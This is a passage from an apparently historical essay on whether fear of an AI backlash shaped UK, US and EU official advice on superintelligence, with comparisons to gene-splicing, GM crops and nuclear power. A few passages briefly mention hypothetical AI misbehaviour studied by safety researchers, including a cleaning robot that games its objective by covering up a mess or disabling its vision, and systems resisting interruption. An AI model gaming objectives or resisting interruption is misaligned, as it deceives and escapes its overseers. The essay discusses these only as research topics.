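The passages closest to the backlash argument are in the second chapter. Many AI researchers and people connected with AI development told the House of Lords committee that Hollywood and sensational reporting had given the public an unduly negative view of AI. They said such stories frightened people and drew attention to remote threats, such as superintelligence, and away from more immediate ones. The committee cited written evidence from Professor John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh for the point about distraction. It attributed the view to its witnesses and did not explicitly adopt it.

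Some of these witnesses also feared that AI would meet hostility like that towards genetically modified crops. Here the members gave their own view too, writing that "there is a risk that GM-style opposition to AI could also grow". They said people had turned against the crops partly because they believed large corporations would get most of the benefits, and that AI might meet the same reaction because much of its work happens out of sight. They concluded that it was "therefore up to businesses" to pass on the gains through better and cheaper services. They did not describe fear of catastrophe as the cause of such opposition.

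The word "therefore" makes the fear of a backlash a stated reason for the advice, but the advice is about consumers. A company could follow it even if the government published a long study of superintelligence. If the members were right about what causes hostility, keeping quiet about extinction would also do little to prevent it, because people can resent a corporation's profits without knowing Bostrom's work.

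The evidence included different explanations for hype about AI. Sarah O'Connor, the employment correspondent of the *Financial Times*, said that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič blamed scientists, who they said often inflated the potential of AI to win prestigious grants. If they are right, exaggeration was bringing money into the field at the time, even if it might harm the field later.

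The members gave the disappointment argument one sentence in this chapter. They wrote that "other witnesses" had warned that excessive hype had damaged the credibility of AI and its researchers in the past and might do so again, but the footnote lists only one submission, from Jerry Fishenden. They did not mention funding. The next paragraph moves on to a different subject, and the members based no recommendation on the warning.

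The committee then had to decide what to do about public opinion. Some witnesses wanted the government to build trust in AI to prevent a backlash. Others objected that certain uses of AI would not deserve trust and that people needed the skills to judge for themselves. Edgerton had told the members that Parliament's job was to give people choices and not to make them "embrace changes that are dictated from above". The committee largely agreed with the objectors. It concluded that the government should build public confidence in how to use AI and "explain the risks", but should not intervene directly in how journalists report on AI or try "to promote an entirely positive view".

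The members heard the backlash argument and accepted that hostility was possible, but rejected the remedy that several of the argument's supporters proposed. Their advice to explain risks mostly concerned present ones, such as biased decisions and the misuse of personal data. They gave a reason for this emphasis in their summary, where they wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". They were calling such fears exaggerated, and therefore mistaken, but did not add that the fears would lead to lost funding or a hostile public.

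Two other parts of the evidence count against the idea that the people around the inquiry wanted frightening subjects kept out. Joseph Reger of Fujitsu proposed a national AI council and told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that it should include sceptics, such as Stephen Hawking, because it needed debates and "a good fight". In November, Ridley recalled "blood-curdling presentations" from ten or fifteen years earlier about how viruses would soon make computing impossible. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, said this had been avoided partly because of government communications and pressure on companies to repair their systems. If he was right, the alarm helped to produce the precautions, and people kept buying computers.

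The committee also used research from institutions that studied extinction. It supported an example of fraud by personalised email by citing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had helped to write. As in the Commons, researchers known for their concern about the distant future were most useful to legislators when they wrote about near-term problems.

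### From the government's response to the follow-up report

The government published its response to the House of Lords committee on 28 June 2018, about ten weeks after the committee's report. Peers debated the report on 19 November. According to Hansard (2018), Clement-Jones told them that the committee's members had worked together intensively for nine months and had largely agreed.

That agreement suggests another possible explanation for the near-term focus. The members came from different parties and had said in the report that AI policy needed consensus. They did not obviously agree about general AI. Giddens could not see how a machine would ever master meaning, while Ridley knew Bostrom's case well enough to debate it. The members may have left superintelligence aside and kept to subjects they could agree on, such as biased data and retraining. No document shows this, but the explanation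 has about as much support as the suggestion that an unstated fear of a winter guided them.

In December 2020 the Lords' Liaison Committee published a follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*. When peers debated it in May 2022, Clement-Jones opened by speaking of the pace at which AI had developed in Britain and abroad during both inquiries and since (Hansard, 2022). The title and the opening remark are slight evidence, but they point to a different worry from the note of caution in 2018. Excitement had not yet collapsed, and the danger now seemed to be that Britain would do too little.

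### The exception of 2021

In September 2021 the government published its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to strengthen Britain's AI industry and research. In it, ministers said they took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning general AI whose goals do not match human interests. The Lords committee had put this risk outside its subject in 2018. The ministers' statement concerned general AI and not specifically superintelligence, but it went further than anything the committee had written in its own voice.

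The strategy acknowledged the risk of another AI winter while calling for more investment in AI and more use of it. It therefore disproves the claim that British officials would not mention the risk for fear of harming the field. They had as much reason as anyone to avoid frightening investors and the public, but they evidently thought they could mention the risk and still promote the industry.

It is weaker evidence of whether they were right. One sentence in a long policy document reaches few voters, and a national campaign about human extinction might have a different effect. Believers in the backlash argument could also reply that the sentence was so brief because the government feared causing alarm. That is hard to test, because a government that thought the risk real but distant might have given it equally little space.

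The exception also does not show that the Lords committee had been wrong three years earlier. AI had advanced in the meantime, and the two documents had different kinds of author. A select committee is expected to base its conclusions on evidence it can cite, and the Lords relied on a computer scientist who said that general AI was not in sight. Ministers and their officials can consult whom they like and need not publish the advice. They could also take a long-term risk seriously without deciding when general AI would arrive, as long as they believed it might. The Lords could have written the same sentence in 2018 without contradicting Wooldridge, who had told them that general AI was not impossible.

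## Official documents in the United States and the European Union, 2016 to 2019

On 12 October 2016, the day the Commons committee published its report on robotics, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, produced the report. It mentions human extinction openly and gives reasons for thinking the subject should have little effect on policy. An AI winter is not among those reasons, although researchers had told the officials who wrote the report about one.

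### The making of the White House report

A new subcommittee with members from twenty departments and agencies developed the report, and one of its chairs was Ed Felten, then the government's deputy chief technology officer. Between late May and early July 2016, the White House science office held five public workshops with universities and other partners. The workshops covered law, social benefits, emerging uses, safety and control, and economic effects, and the AAAI helped host the one on social benefits. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and a public request for information brought 161 written responses. AI researchers therefore had several chances to raise the warning, and at least two of their societies did.

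### The case for setting superintelligence aside

The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and general AI. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that nobody would achieve general AI for "at least decades". In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

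The evidence for this consensus was weaker than the phrase "very unlikely" suggests. In a footnote, the council said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In a later chapter it cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half of the researchers gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, only 24 years away. The council called these predictions highly uncertain, and cited a review that had found technology forecasts of more than ten years rarely better than a coin toss.

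The council also cited past hype as a reason to discount forecasts. It recalled Herbert Simon's failed chess prediction of 1957 and some wildly optimistic predictions about machine translation, but did not say that these predictions had led to funding cuts.

It then described how intelligent machines might design still more intelligent ones until people were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". A footnote called such explosive growth far from certain and perhaps impossible. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", mainly because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while also funding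 research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

This is a better argument than saying that superintelligence is far away, because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Its weak point is the claim that the policies would be almost the same, which the council made without comparing any. A government that took the danger seriously could spend fifty times as much on research into controlling advanced machines as one that did not. Work on present risks may also do little to prepare governments for later ones. Officials who test sentencing software for bias learn a good deal about testing, but much less about how to control a machine more capable than its testers.

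The council did make some recommendations with general AI in mind. It wanted the subcommittee to watch for milestones and report on them to senior officials, and it wanted the government to monitor progress abroad. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three signs that general AI might be getting closer:

- a single system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks, such as all the routine cleaning of a house;
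- one method replaces several that researchers had previously needed for different problems;
- researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others.

The council's example of transfer learning was a hypothetical system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By 2023 the public was using language models that could do all of this, so at least one of the signs was useful to watch for.

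MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes an interview with *Wired* in which President Obama made a similar suggestion. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw some prudence in choosing benchmarks that would show it coming, perhaps over three or five decades, so that a later generation could "figure it out". This plan works only if people have enough time to prepare between the first clear sign and the arrival of dangerous machines. Neither Obama nor the council estimated how much time there would be or how much people would need.

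### Where the AI winter appears

The phrase "AI winter" appears once in the report, in the chapter on research funding. Leading researchers had told officials that enthusiasm and investment had fluctuated over recent decades, and that one low period was known by that name. They stressed the need for sustained investment because major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more to move from the laboratory to industry. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there would not be enough of it. The National Science and Technology Council recommended a steady increase in research spending, especially on basic and long-term work that companies were unlikely to fund. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

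The report therefore includes the warning but does not tie it to the advice on superintelligence. Its argument that the same policies were right in either case does not depend on the sentence about the AI winter. The researchers' point resembled the one James Hendler made in 2008, and the council used it to support research with distant benefits.

The council wrote that some influential industry leaders had drawn attention to fears of superintelligence, and it contrasted those fears with a more positive view held by many researchers. It did not argue that such fears would damage the field. Its one prediction about public concern was that if competition made companies more secretive about their research, progress would become harder to monitor and public concern might grow.

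### The research plan

A separate task force, with members from the main research agencies, wrote a companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan was meant to set priorities for federal research, particularly in areas that industry would probably neglect.

The task force also accepted most researchers' view that general AI was decades away, but it drew a different conclusion. It wrote that general AI would require "a long-term, sustained research effort" and listed it among the subjects that deserved federal investment. As evidence that long-term research could produce results, it cited the World Wide Web and deep learning, which it traced to work in the 1960s that took more than 30 years to mature.

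The plan also has a passage on long-term safety. The task force wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. It called for research on four kinds of protection:

- systems that monitor themselves and check that their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals;
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it;
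- methods by which a system can infer what its users value or intend;
- value frameworks that provably survive the system's changes to itself.

These problems mainly worry people who take superintelligence seriously, yet they appear in a plan for spending public money. The task force did not cite an AI winter as a reason for or against this work. The plan is a clear exception to the near-term focus of official advice in these years. It set no budgets and left each agency to choose its own projects, so its inclusion of long-term safety shows that officials considered the subject respectable, but not that they spent much on it.

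### What the submissions asked for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, published a selection of the 161 responses to the White House's request for information. The selection shows some of the arguments officials received, but not how common any opinion was overall, because MIRI chose responses relevant to safety and long-term outcomes.

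The groups most worried about superintelligence asked mainly for research. Bostrom's institute proposed four "shovel ready" topics: how to supervise a system when people can rarely check its work, how to stop a system from resisting interruption, how to prevent it from gaming its objective, and how to infer what users want. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money to help researchers address the problem before it caused serious trouble. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of January 2015, asked for more funding across a long list of technical subjects. Nate Soares of MIRI also wanted developers to cooperate to avoid a race, and recommended against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about AI's future.

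Much of this appears in the two documents in some form. The White House report describes supervision and the gaming of objectives at length, with the example of a cleaning robot that might cover up a mess or disable its own vision to avoid seeing one. The research plan includes learning what users value. Neither document's discussion of safety covers resistance to interruption. The submissions may not have been the source of any of this, because the cleaning robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author had spoken at the workshop on safety and control.

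MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable". This approval makes the council's main argument more credible. In 2016, people who feared superintelligence were asking for technical research and no broad regulation, which people who did not fear it could also accept, so the two groups' policies were similar. They diverged once worried people began asking for limits on the development of more capable systems.

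Two professional societies gave officials this warning. Writing for the AAAI, Stephen Smith said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that recent successes at narrow problems had led people to believe wrongly that machines had general intelligence. He added that "AI research should not be curtailed because of false perceptions of threat". This is a brief backlash argument in which the harm is curtailed research. Smith still thought the dangers of AI should be discussed, since he also asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

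Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, described waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism about AI and thought both were harmful. People who expect too much of AI may use it where they should not, he wrote, and the unavoidable disappointment can lead to a "backlash against AI research" and fewer innovations. He also complained that celebrities and science fiction had made parts of the public afraid of superhuman machines, but he attributed the risk of a backlash to products that fail and did not claim that this fear would cause one.

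Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" had no place in serious policy discussions and that officials should not describe AI in alarming terms unless the risk could be quantified. The council did not follow this advice entirely, because it plainly described the possibility of extinction before explaining why that should not drive policy. It did recommend progress towards a mature field of safety engineering, as Smith had wanted.

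These submissions are the best evidence about the warning's influence in Washington. Officials had received both arguments in writing from organisations they respected and could have cited either as a reason for playing down superintelligence, but they gave a different reason. They may still have found the warning persuasive without saying so, though there is no positive evidence that they did.

### Too little alarm, or about the right amount

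Bill Hibbard, whose book *Super-Intelligent Machines* appeared in 2002, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) to the council's statement that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He wrote that the people in the White House science office were very smart, and that he suspected they knew the mobile computing comparison was too weak but offered it "to avoid alarming the public".

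Hibbard gave no evidence of that motive, and officials trying to avoid alarm would probably not have mentioned extinction. They may have believed the comparison, which fits their forecast that general AI was decades away. Hibbard himself predicted that machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He also feared that artificial brains would vary in size as much as buildings do, so people who could afford the largest would become richer and buy even larger ones. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system. That demand does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, so the council could have adopted it without changing its forecast.

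Alan Bundy's *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) said that the report "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity and brings "a note of sanity" to an over-excited debate. Bundy had argued that the danger came from machines that were too dumb. The report did, however, discuss the singularity and recommend watching for general AI. His criticisms concerned nearer problems. He thought the council had said nothing about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collected, and had not explained how doctors could rely on a diagnosis that a program could not justify. He expected job losses to come faster than society could adjust, perhaps with a period of mass unemployment.

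Bundy also wanted a public debate about AI, including the dangers of the singularity, and thought people first needed to understand the difference between narrow and general AI. He did not ask anyone to keep quiet about superintelligence to protect research. He based his approval on the council's judgement that the singularity was a long way off, if it came at all, and that the immediate actions should be the same either way.

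### The Senate hearing

On 30 November 2016, seven weeks after the White House report, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". It was the first hearing in Congress devoted solely to AI, according to the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate Commerce Committee's notice of the hearing, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), cited the White House report.

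CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) records that Cruz, who chaired the subcommittee, opened by comparing AI's potential to that of the Industrial Revolution, the assembly line, flight and the internet. He said many people believed that perhaps no other technology would shape the next 50 years more. He and other senators then worried that the United States might lose its lead. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* quotes Cruz's warning against "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and other foreign governments. Feigenbaum had made a similar appeal about Japan.

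The witnesses included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had set up the AAAI's panel on long-term futures; Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon; and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's two chairmen, had publicly warned about AI, but Brockman mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction in *Statement of Greg Brockman*. He asked for safety, security and ethics to be part of AI from the start, and pointed to the internet, whose designers had added security as an afterthought and whose users were still suffering the consequences.

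Brockman did discuss hype, saying that it was very easy to sensationalise AI research and that advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades". He proposed to deal with this by measuring progress. In 2004, for example, DARPA held a race for self-driving cars over a 150-mile desert course, and the best car travelled seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course in a simulated city. Results like these let legislators see how fast a technology is improving without trusting enthusiasts or sceptics. Brockman wanted the government to run more such contests, monitor the whole field and forecast its progress.

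People who warn of hype usually advise officials not to discuss distant systems, but Brockman wanted them to collect evidence that would show whether those systems are still distant. This would also help keep officials from dismissing a real advance because earlier claims were false. Brockman thought such an advance had begun. He told the senators that the field was moving "from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", whereas the White House had seen a chasm between the two. The disagreement was partly about words, because by general systems he meant ones with several abilities that could improvise when they ran into trouble, which is a lower standard than matching people at everything.

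Brockman also asked Congress to maintain or increase funding for basic research. He said the United States led in AI but had "hardly a monopoly", since Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image-recognition contest that year and South Korea had announced a billion-dollar fund. He did not suggest that fear or disappointment threatened funding. He repeated an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035. This forecast, like the Barclays estimate in the Commons report, was more likely to disappoint funders than a warning about superintelligence was.

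### JASON's advice to the Defense Department

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, was blunter than the White House in its January 2017 report to the Defense Department on AI and general AI. It wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best. In its view, these claims came from predictions about general AI, a small research area that had drawn attention out of proportion to its size and success.

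The group advised the department to keep its investment in general AI modest because the area was not advancing rapidly. It saw more promise in using AI to extend people's abilities. It was also concerned about deep learning because engineers had no good way to verify that such systems would be reliable enough for military use.

JASON based this advice on the slow progress of general AI and did not cite the warning as a reason. It did consider the publicity excessive, which is one premise of both arguments, but its recommendation rested on where research money would be productive. Its advice also differed from that of the federal research plan three months earlier, although both treated general AI as far off. The difference is probably due partly to their tasks, since the Defense Department had to decide which technologies would help its forces, while the plan was required to identify research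 that industry would neglect.

### The European guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, invited comments, and published the final text on 8 April 2019.

The draft's section on critical concerns covered identification of people without their consent, AI systems that pose as humans, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and possible longer-term dangers. The longer-term dangers the group named were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself without supervision. It said these still seemed very distant, but advised readers to keep them in mind because rare and unforeseen events can have large effects. The group also said its members had not agreed on how serious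 the concerns in this section were, and asked the public for views.

In the final text the group kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns but moved the examples to a footnote. It wrote there that some people counted general AI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness among such concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic. The group also called for regular assessment of long-term concerns, because their effects could be great and their development was uncertain. Moving the examples made superintelligence less prominent, and the footnote suggests that the most likely reason was disagreement among the members.

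One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, made the disagreement public. On the day of publication he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the guidelines were short-sighted and deliberately vague and that they ignored long-term risks. He and a colleague had been assigned to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. These included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people could no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether. He also pointed out that only four of the 52 members were ethicists.

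Metzinger was a disappointed participant, but his account of how concern for an industry's image can affect official advice is plausible. The pressure he described extended beyond superintelligence. Members also objected to firm prohibitions on weapons and citizen scoring, both of which were possible with existing technology. Companies that might face such prohibitions had a commercial reason to resist them, whatever they believed about past AI winters.

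The final guidelines contain a weaker form of the backlash argument. The group wrote that if AI systems and the people behind them did not deserve trust, the public might be slow to adopt them and Europe would lose much of the benefit. It gave this as a reason for its requirements on safety, privacy and fairness, but not for moving superintelligence to a footnote. The disappointment argument plays no part in either decision.

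### Forecasts, visible harms, remits and China

The White House, JASON and the European group all described general AI as distant. If the warning does not explain the near-term focus of their documents, this forecast explains a good part of it. But the forecast was not enough by itself, because the research plan accepted it and still called for work on self-improving machines. Officials also had to believe that they could do little about superintelligence right away, or that their other policies would cover it.

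Officials had other work to do on harms that people could already see. The National Science and Technology Council cited evidence that a commercial program used by some American judges produced racially biased scores for the risk that a defendant would reoffend. It also described a photo-captioning program that had labelled some dark-skinned faces as gorillas, although tests had shown it to be accurate on most pictures. Such cases had identifiable victims, and officials could respond by testing the software or attaching conditions to grants. The council's explicit statement that present risks were the best place to begin supports this explanation.

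The agencies' responsibilities support the same conclusion, though less directly. Several of the report's 23 recommendations concern self-driving vehicles, drones and air traffic control, for which the Department of Transportation already had rules or staff. Such a department has no obvious way to regulate a machine that nobody knows how to build. Responsibilities can also lead officials to look further ahead, as when the government told the research task force to concentrate on what companies would not fund.

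Competition with China is a weaker explanation for the documents of 2016. The White House report does not name China as a rival, although the research plan noted that the United States no longer led the world in the number of journal articles on deep learning. Rivalry was much more prominent in the Senate, and it became official policy on 11 February 2019, when President Trump signed an order on "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". After that order, NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) updated the earlier plan. A government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to promote AI and to avoid rules that might slow it down. It also has a reason to watch for general AI, which would give a very large advantage to the first country to build it. Rivalry therefore explains the requests for money better than the lack of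 attention to superintelligence.

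## Comparable technologies: gene-splicing, nuclear power, modified crops and nanotechnology

The two AI winters do not provide a test of the backlash argument, so its supporters and critics have to reason from other technologies. Witnesses told Parliament about genetically modified crops, and Stuart Russell wrote about nuclear power. Gene-splicing and nanotechnology are at least as relevant, because scientists in both fields had to decide how openly to discuss a possible catastrophe while depending on public money.

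### Gene-splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one species to DNA from another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, among them James Watson, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied.

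About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with journalists present. They agreed that most gene-splicing work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated hazard of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they would postpone the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into rules for its grant-holders.

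The alarm caused political trouble. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. A panel of local citizens heard the evidence and recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977, but none became law. NIH began to relax its rules at the end of the decade, as experiments showed less danger than the scientists had feared.

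Investors still backed gene-splicing. Genentech, founded in 1976 to sell products of the technique, raised about $35 million when it first offered shares to the public in October 1980, and the share price more than doubled that day. In 1982 American regulators approved the company's first drug, human insulin made by bacteria.

Gene-splicing is strong evidence against the claim that open talk of catastrophe must cost a field its funding. Leading researchers raised the alarm themselves, newspapers reported it widely, some politicians turned hostile, and funding still grew. It is much weaker evidence that the alarm helped. Watson later said the pause had been a mistake, and the field might have grown sooner without it.

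Unlike most other scientists who have raised concerns about their work, the biologists also had the advantage of being able to describe a specific hazard, the escape of a bacterium from a laboratory, and offer a remedy within months. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Someone who accepts the backlash argument could reply that the public stayed fairly calm partly because the scientists discussed only dangers they knew how to reduce.

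### Modified crops

Food made with the same technique eventually met a very different reception, but it sold well at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from modified tomatoes and labelled as such. It cost less per gram than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins in a little over three years.

Later in 1996, modified soya began to arrive from the United States. Monsanto had altered the plants to survive its weedkiller, which helped farmers but not consumers. Exporters mixed modified and ordinary soya, so food manufacturers could not easily tell customers which they were buying.

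Opponents of modified crops feared unknown effects on health, the spread of altered genes to wild plants, harm to farmland wildlife, and control of the food supply by a few companies. Environmental groups led the opposition, and the Prince of Wales and several national newspapers joined it. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Reviewers for the Royal Society found the experiments too flawed to support that conclusion, but by then supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products. Shops stopped selling the modified tomato purée in 1999.

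In response, ministers agreed with the industry to delay commercial growing of modified crops until large field trials had measured the effects on wildlife. European governments approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004. In March 2004 the British government approved one variety of maize with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The agricultural company Syngenta announced the same year that it would move its work on modified plants from Berkshire to North Carolina. By 2022 no British farmer had grown a modified crop commercially.

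British plant science therefore lost customers and private research, and its companies lost public trust. Of the four cases, this one best supports the backlash argument. But public funding for plant genetics continued, and the area that farmers worldwide planted with modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 81 million in 2004.

Alarm, the lack of any benefit to shoppers and distrust of companies could each explain what happened in Britain. The House of Lords committee on AI stressed the last two, and wrote that companies and researchers had struggled to explain what individual consumers would gain, particularly in rich countries. Sales of the modified purée partly support this view, since people bought it when it was cheap and clearly labelled. But it was still cheap and clearly labelled when shops withdrew it in 1999, so the lack of a benefit can't have been the whole cause,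 and alarm must have contributed.

The public had recent reasons to believe that alarm. For years ministers had said that British beef was safe despite an epidemic of the cattle disease BSE. In March 1996, a month after the purée went on sale, they admitted that the disease had probably begun to kill people. Around 2000, researchers held group discussions about modified food in five European countries. Participants kept asking who needed it, who would profit and who would take responsibility if it went wrong, and they often mentioned BSE. False official assurances had led people to distrust later ones, and the same alarm would probably have done less harm to a government people trusted.

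British patients with diabetes injected insulin from modified bacteria throughout the controversy over modified crops, and almost nobody protested. People were evidently willing to accept genetic modification when they could see its purpose. The Royal Society told the House of Lords committee that members of the public judged machine learning in much the same way, by asking who was using it, for what purpose and for whose benefit.

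Nick Jennings told MPs that nobody engaged the public about genetically modified crops early enough. The government sponsored a national debate in the summer of 2003, after five years of argument. More than half of the roughly 37,000 people who returned its questionnaire said they never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain, and the organisers reported that people became more worried as they learned more. This counts against the assumption that information calms people, though it does not show that earlier engagement would have failed, because the participants were self-selected and the debate came late.

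The case of modified crops gives little support to leaving superintelligence out of official advice. Campaigners and newspapers raised the alarm about the crops; it did not start with developers or official advisers discussing a remote catastrophe. Most of the developers and advisers were offering reassurance.

### Nuclear power

Russell drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), he blamed the industry's slow growth on the disasters at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to do so. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

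There is good evidence that false reassurance preceded the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 1975 an American government study compared the risk of death from a reactor accident with that from a falling meteorite. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission later found that years without a serious accident had turned a belief in the plants' safety into a conviction. Soviet officials knew that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of a reactor like Chernobyl's, but did not properly warn its operators. At Fukushima, the owner's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but managers put off building defences.

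Industry and politicians may have continued to play down nuclear risk after the accidents. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) describes their official position as a mixture of underestimating the risk and being "disingenuous about it to the public". It still proposes a very large programme of nuclear research as the remedy, which shows that a person can think a technology is more dangerous than officials admit and want governments to spend more on it.

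Reactor orders and costs fit Russell's account less well. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, and later cancelled every reactor they ordered after that year. They placed no orders between 1978 and the 2000s. The decline had therefore begun more than five years before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and building costs were rising quickly. The 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates.

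This affects Russell's comparison of capacity. A reactor often took ten years or more to build, so many of those that opened in the mid-1980s had been ordered in the early 1970s. Openings would have fallen sharply in the 1990s even without the Chernobyl accident. Accidents also raised costs, because regulators demanded changes to half-built plants and the delays were expensive, so nobody can completely separate the effects of accidents from those of cost. Chernobyl's effect is clearest in Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum the next year. South Korea, by contrast, kept building reactors.

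The American slump is at least as good an example of the disappointment argument. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Utilities bought reactors expecting cheap power, found that they cost far more than estimated, and stopped buying. The cost would have been a reason to cancel orders even if no one had warned about meltdowns.

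Public opinion followed the accidents more closely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, about a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, 70 to 80 per cent of Americans supported nuclear energy in the early 1970s and fewer than 40 per cent did after Three Mile Island. Since the 1990s support has mostly stayed between about 40 and 60 per cent, despite Fukushima. Investment can evidently change independently of public support, since utilities had stopped ordering reactors while most Americans still approved of them, and the partial recovery in support brought very few orders.

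Officials had also discussed catastrophe long before the slump. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on regulating advanced AI, explains that the Act capped the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it could obtain. Utilities ordered more than 200 reactors over the next two decades despite the study's estimate, though the cap meant that they would not have to pay for most of the damage.

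Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK offered aviation as a better model. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016 that people are comfortable flying because they know a regulator oversees the industry and a proper investigation follows every accident. Airlines have thrived even though investigators describe their failures in public. But engineers also learn from each crash how to prevent the next one, and they could not do so after an accident that left nobody alive.

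Russell drew a different comparison, with nuclear physics, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting energy from atoms moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and then conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell thought physicists had denied this was possible because they did not want it to be true, and that some AI researchers now did the same because they feared AI "might get a bad name". He had no direct evidence of either motive. The story is better evidence that an eminent scientist can dismiss something as impossible less than a day before someone works out how it could be done.

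Some people may even welcome an accident if it leads to restrictions. Russell told NDTV in 2026 that the head of an AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. The remark is second-hand and anonymous, but whoever made it saw tighter rules as a benefit, whereas in the backlash argument they are a loss.

### Nanotechnology

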